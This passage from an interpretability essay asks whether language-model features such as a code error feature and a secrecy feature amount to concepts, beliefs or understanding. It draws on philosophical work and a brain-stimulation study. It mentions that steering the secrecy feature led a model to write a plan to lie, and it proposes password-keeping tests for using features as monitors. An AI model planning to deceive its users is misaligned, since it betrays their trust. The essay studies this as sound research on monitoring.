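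It seems better to tie the claim that the code error feature represents errors to a particular task. A model might use the feature to predict what a terminal will print but not to review a user's program. Saying that the feature represents errors for the first task would then be accurate, but the general claim would hide a difference that matters to anyone who wants to use the feature as a monitor.

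### From concepts to beliefs

A model can represent the concept of an error without believing that a particular program contains one. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what it would take for something inside a model to work like a belief. They look for an internal tag that marks a claim as true or false and helps determine the output. Such a tag has to meet four requirements:

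- Accuracy: it should usually be right about claims whose truth is known.
- Coherence: if it marks "this program has an error" as true, it should mark "this program has no error" as false.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way for different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it when deciding what to write.

Each is a matter of degree. The more fully a tag meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

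Herrmann and Levinstein focus on internal activity because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work well on models. A researcher can let a person choose between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, and the choice shows which claim the person thinks is more likely. A model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and change every number in a model, which they can't do with a brain. Models now act as agents, so there is more of their behaviour to study than in 2024, though internal access is still an advantage.

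The "correct answer" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to this standard than the deception features do. It usually favoured the right option, even when the model went on to choose the wrong one. This is good evidence of accuracy on one set of questions, but it doesn't establish coherence or uniformity. The feature also shows that use is a matter of degree, because another feature sometimes determined the answer instead.

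In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) points out that much interpretability research finds concepts, whereas beliefs and desires are attitudes to propositions, which can be true or false. The concept "Golden Gate Bridge" is neither true nor false, but the proposition "the bridge is in San Francisco" is true. Chalmers proposes the goal of "thought logging", which means recording the propositions a system believes, wants or considers over time.

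An active feature can show that a concept is present without showing the model's attitude toward it. When the secrecy feature is active, the model may be reading about someone's secret, imagining one for a story or planning to keep one from the user. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that features for consciousness and emotion may be active because the model is about to tell a user that it has no emotions.

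Where a feature activates adds some detail. The code error feature activates at the misspelt variable, which helps connect the concept of an error to a particular piece of code. But the feature's activation there is a single number, which can't specify which claim the model accepts about that code. To learn that, researchers would have to find out how the feature combines with others, such as those for the variable and the function.

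### Grades of understanding

Understanding may come in grades, rather than being a single ability that a model either has or lacks. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three. Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which something appears. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of how those facts change. Principled understanding finds a general rule or procedure behind many facts, so that a model no longer needs to memorise them one by one.

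A small network trained on clock arithmetic can first memorise the training answers and later develop a general procedure that also works on new sums. Researchers have reverse-engineered such procedures, and this is much stronger evidence of understanding than finding a feature for addition.

The code error feature is reasonable evidence of the conceptual grade, because it is active for both a misspelt name in C and a division by zero in Python, which look nothing alike. The next grade includes knowing that a particular function currently adds its inputs. The addition feature is some evidence of this, since it follows the operation from one function to another. Principled understanding of errors would require a procedure for working out whether unfamiliar code will fail. One active feature can't show that the model has such a procedure, because the feature might instead result from many separate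 rules of thumb.

Beckmann and Queloz also emphasise that a model can use several mechanisms side by side for the same task, some principled and others shallow. So a model could understand the errors in one program but only recognise a familiar pattern in the next.

#### Sceptical arguments

Some researchers doubt that a language model could reach any of these grades. Shanahan (2022), whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued that a basic language model has no real knowledge because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences.

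Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do that. Training a model to predict text might likewise lead it to track facts that make text predictable. The reply shows that a model trained to predict text could have knowledge, but not that any model does. Experiments on internal features are one way to test whether a model has it.

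Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They imagine a clever octopus that listens in on messages between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their replies well. But when one of them is threatened by a bear and asks how to use some sticks for defence, the octopus has no useful answer because it has never connected words with things.

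Language models now answer questions like this well, so the imagined failure is no longer a good test. The argument about meaning could still be right, since a model can draw its answers from texts about bears and sticks. Herrmann and Levinstein report two replies from philosophers. Some hold that a model's words can refer to things because of how the writers of its training data used those words. Others hold that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

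Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained only on Java programs couldn't learn what the programs do when they run. But ordinary training data also contains terminal sessions, in which the output appears below the code. For a program that only prints text, that output is the actual effect of running it. Their objection is therefore weaker for code errors than for secrecy, where text describes people hiding things but doesn't include the hiding itself.

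Steering can't settle this dispute. Bender and Koller's objection is about how the model relates to the world, and clamping a feature tests only how that feature affects the model's output. A sceptic can therefore accept that turning up the secrecy feature makes the model write a plan to lie, and still hold that the plan is only more text.

### Stimulating the face area of the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they stimulate a brain. *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception* (Parvizi et al., 2012) describes a man who had electrodes in his brain as part of his epilepsy treatment. Some lay over areas that respond more to faces than to other objects. When the researchers applied a current there, the face of the doctor in front of him seemed to change. "You just turned into somebody else," he said. Other objects seemed to change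 much less, and sham stimulation had no such effect.

The experiment shows that these areas are causally involved in seeing faces. It doesn't show that they understand what a face is, or that they could produce the experience without the rest of the brain. The current also activates many neurons together in a way that ordinary vision doesn't, so the out-of-range objection applies too.

Neuroscientists can draw a stronger conclusion about these areas because they have other evidence. Damage to this part of the brain, the counterpart of ablation, can leave people unable to recognise faces, which is evidence that the brain normally uses it for that task. The sham trials and the comparison with other objects are also better evidence that the effect is specific than single examples of clamping are.

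The patient's behaviour had already shown that he understood what faces are. He could recognise people, talk about them and notice that something had gone wrong with his perception. Stimulation with electrodes helped to locate part of that ability. Whether a language model has any such understanding is disputed, so locating something that influences its output doesn't show that we have located part of its understanding. Evidence that the model can tell a change in its own state from a change in the text might help, but so far that evidence is mixed.

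### The code error and secrecy features

The table applies the five steps to the two features. For both, the main gap is evidence of use.

| Step | Code error feature | Secrecy feature |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Good evidence for errors that cause visible failures, in three programming languages; no rates of false alarms or misses | Active on varied texts about secrets; no test of whether it tracks the model's own secrets |
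| Effect | Fitting effects in both directions, but only single examples without a control direction | One fitting example, in which the model planned to lie; no control direction |
| Use | Not established, because the experiments used clamps outside the natural range | Not established, for the same reason |
| Representation | Plausible, but it is unclear whether the feature stands for faulty code or a coming error message | Unclear whether it stands for secrecy as a subject or an aim to keep a secret; no known natural mistake |
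| Understanding | Some evidence of the conceptual grade; no test of a general procedure for finding errors | Little evidence from the feature itself; the written plan shows more about the model's abilities |

To begin to provide the missing evidence for code errors, researchers could give the model many ordinary programs with bugs, set the code error feature to zero, and measure whether the model becomes less likely to predict the right error message. For secrecy, they could ask the model to keep a password confidential, set the secrecy feature to zero, and see whether the model becomes more likely to reveal the password. In both cases, they could use unrelated features with similar activations as controls.
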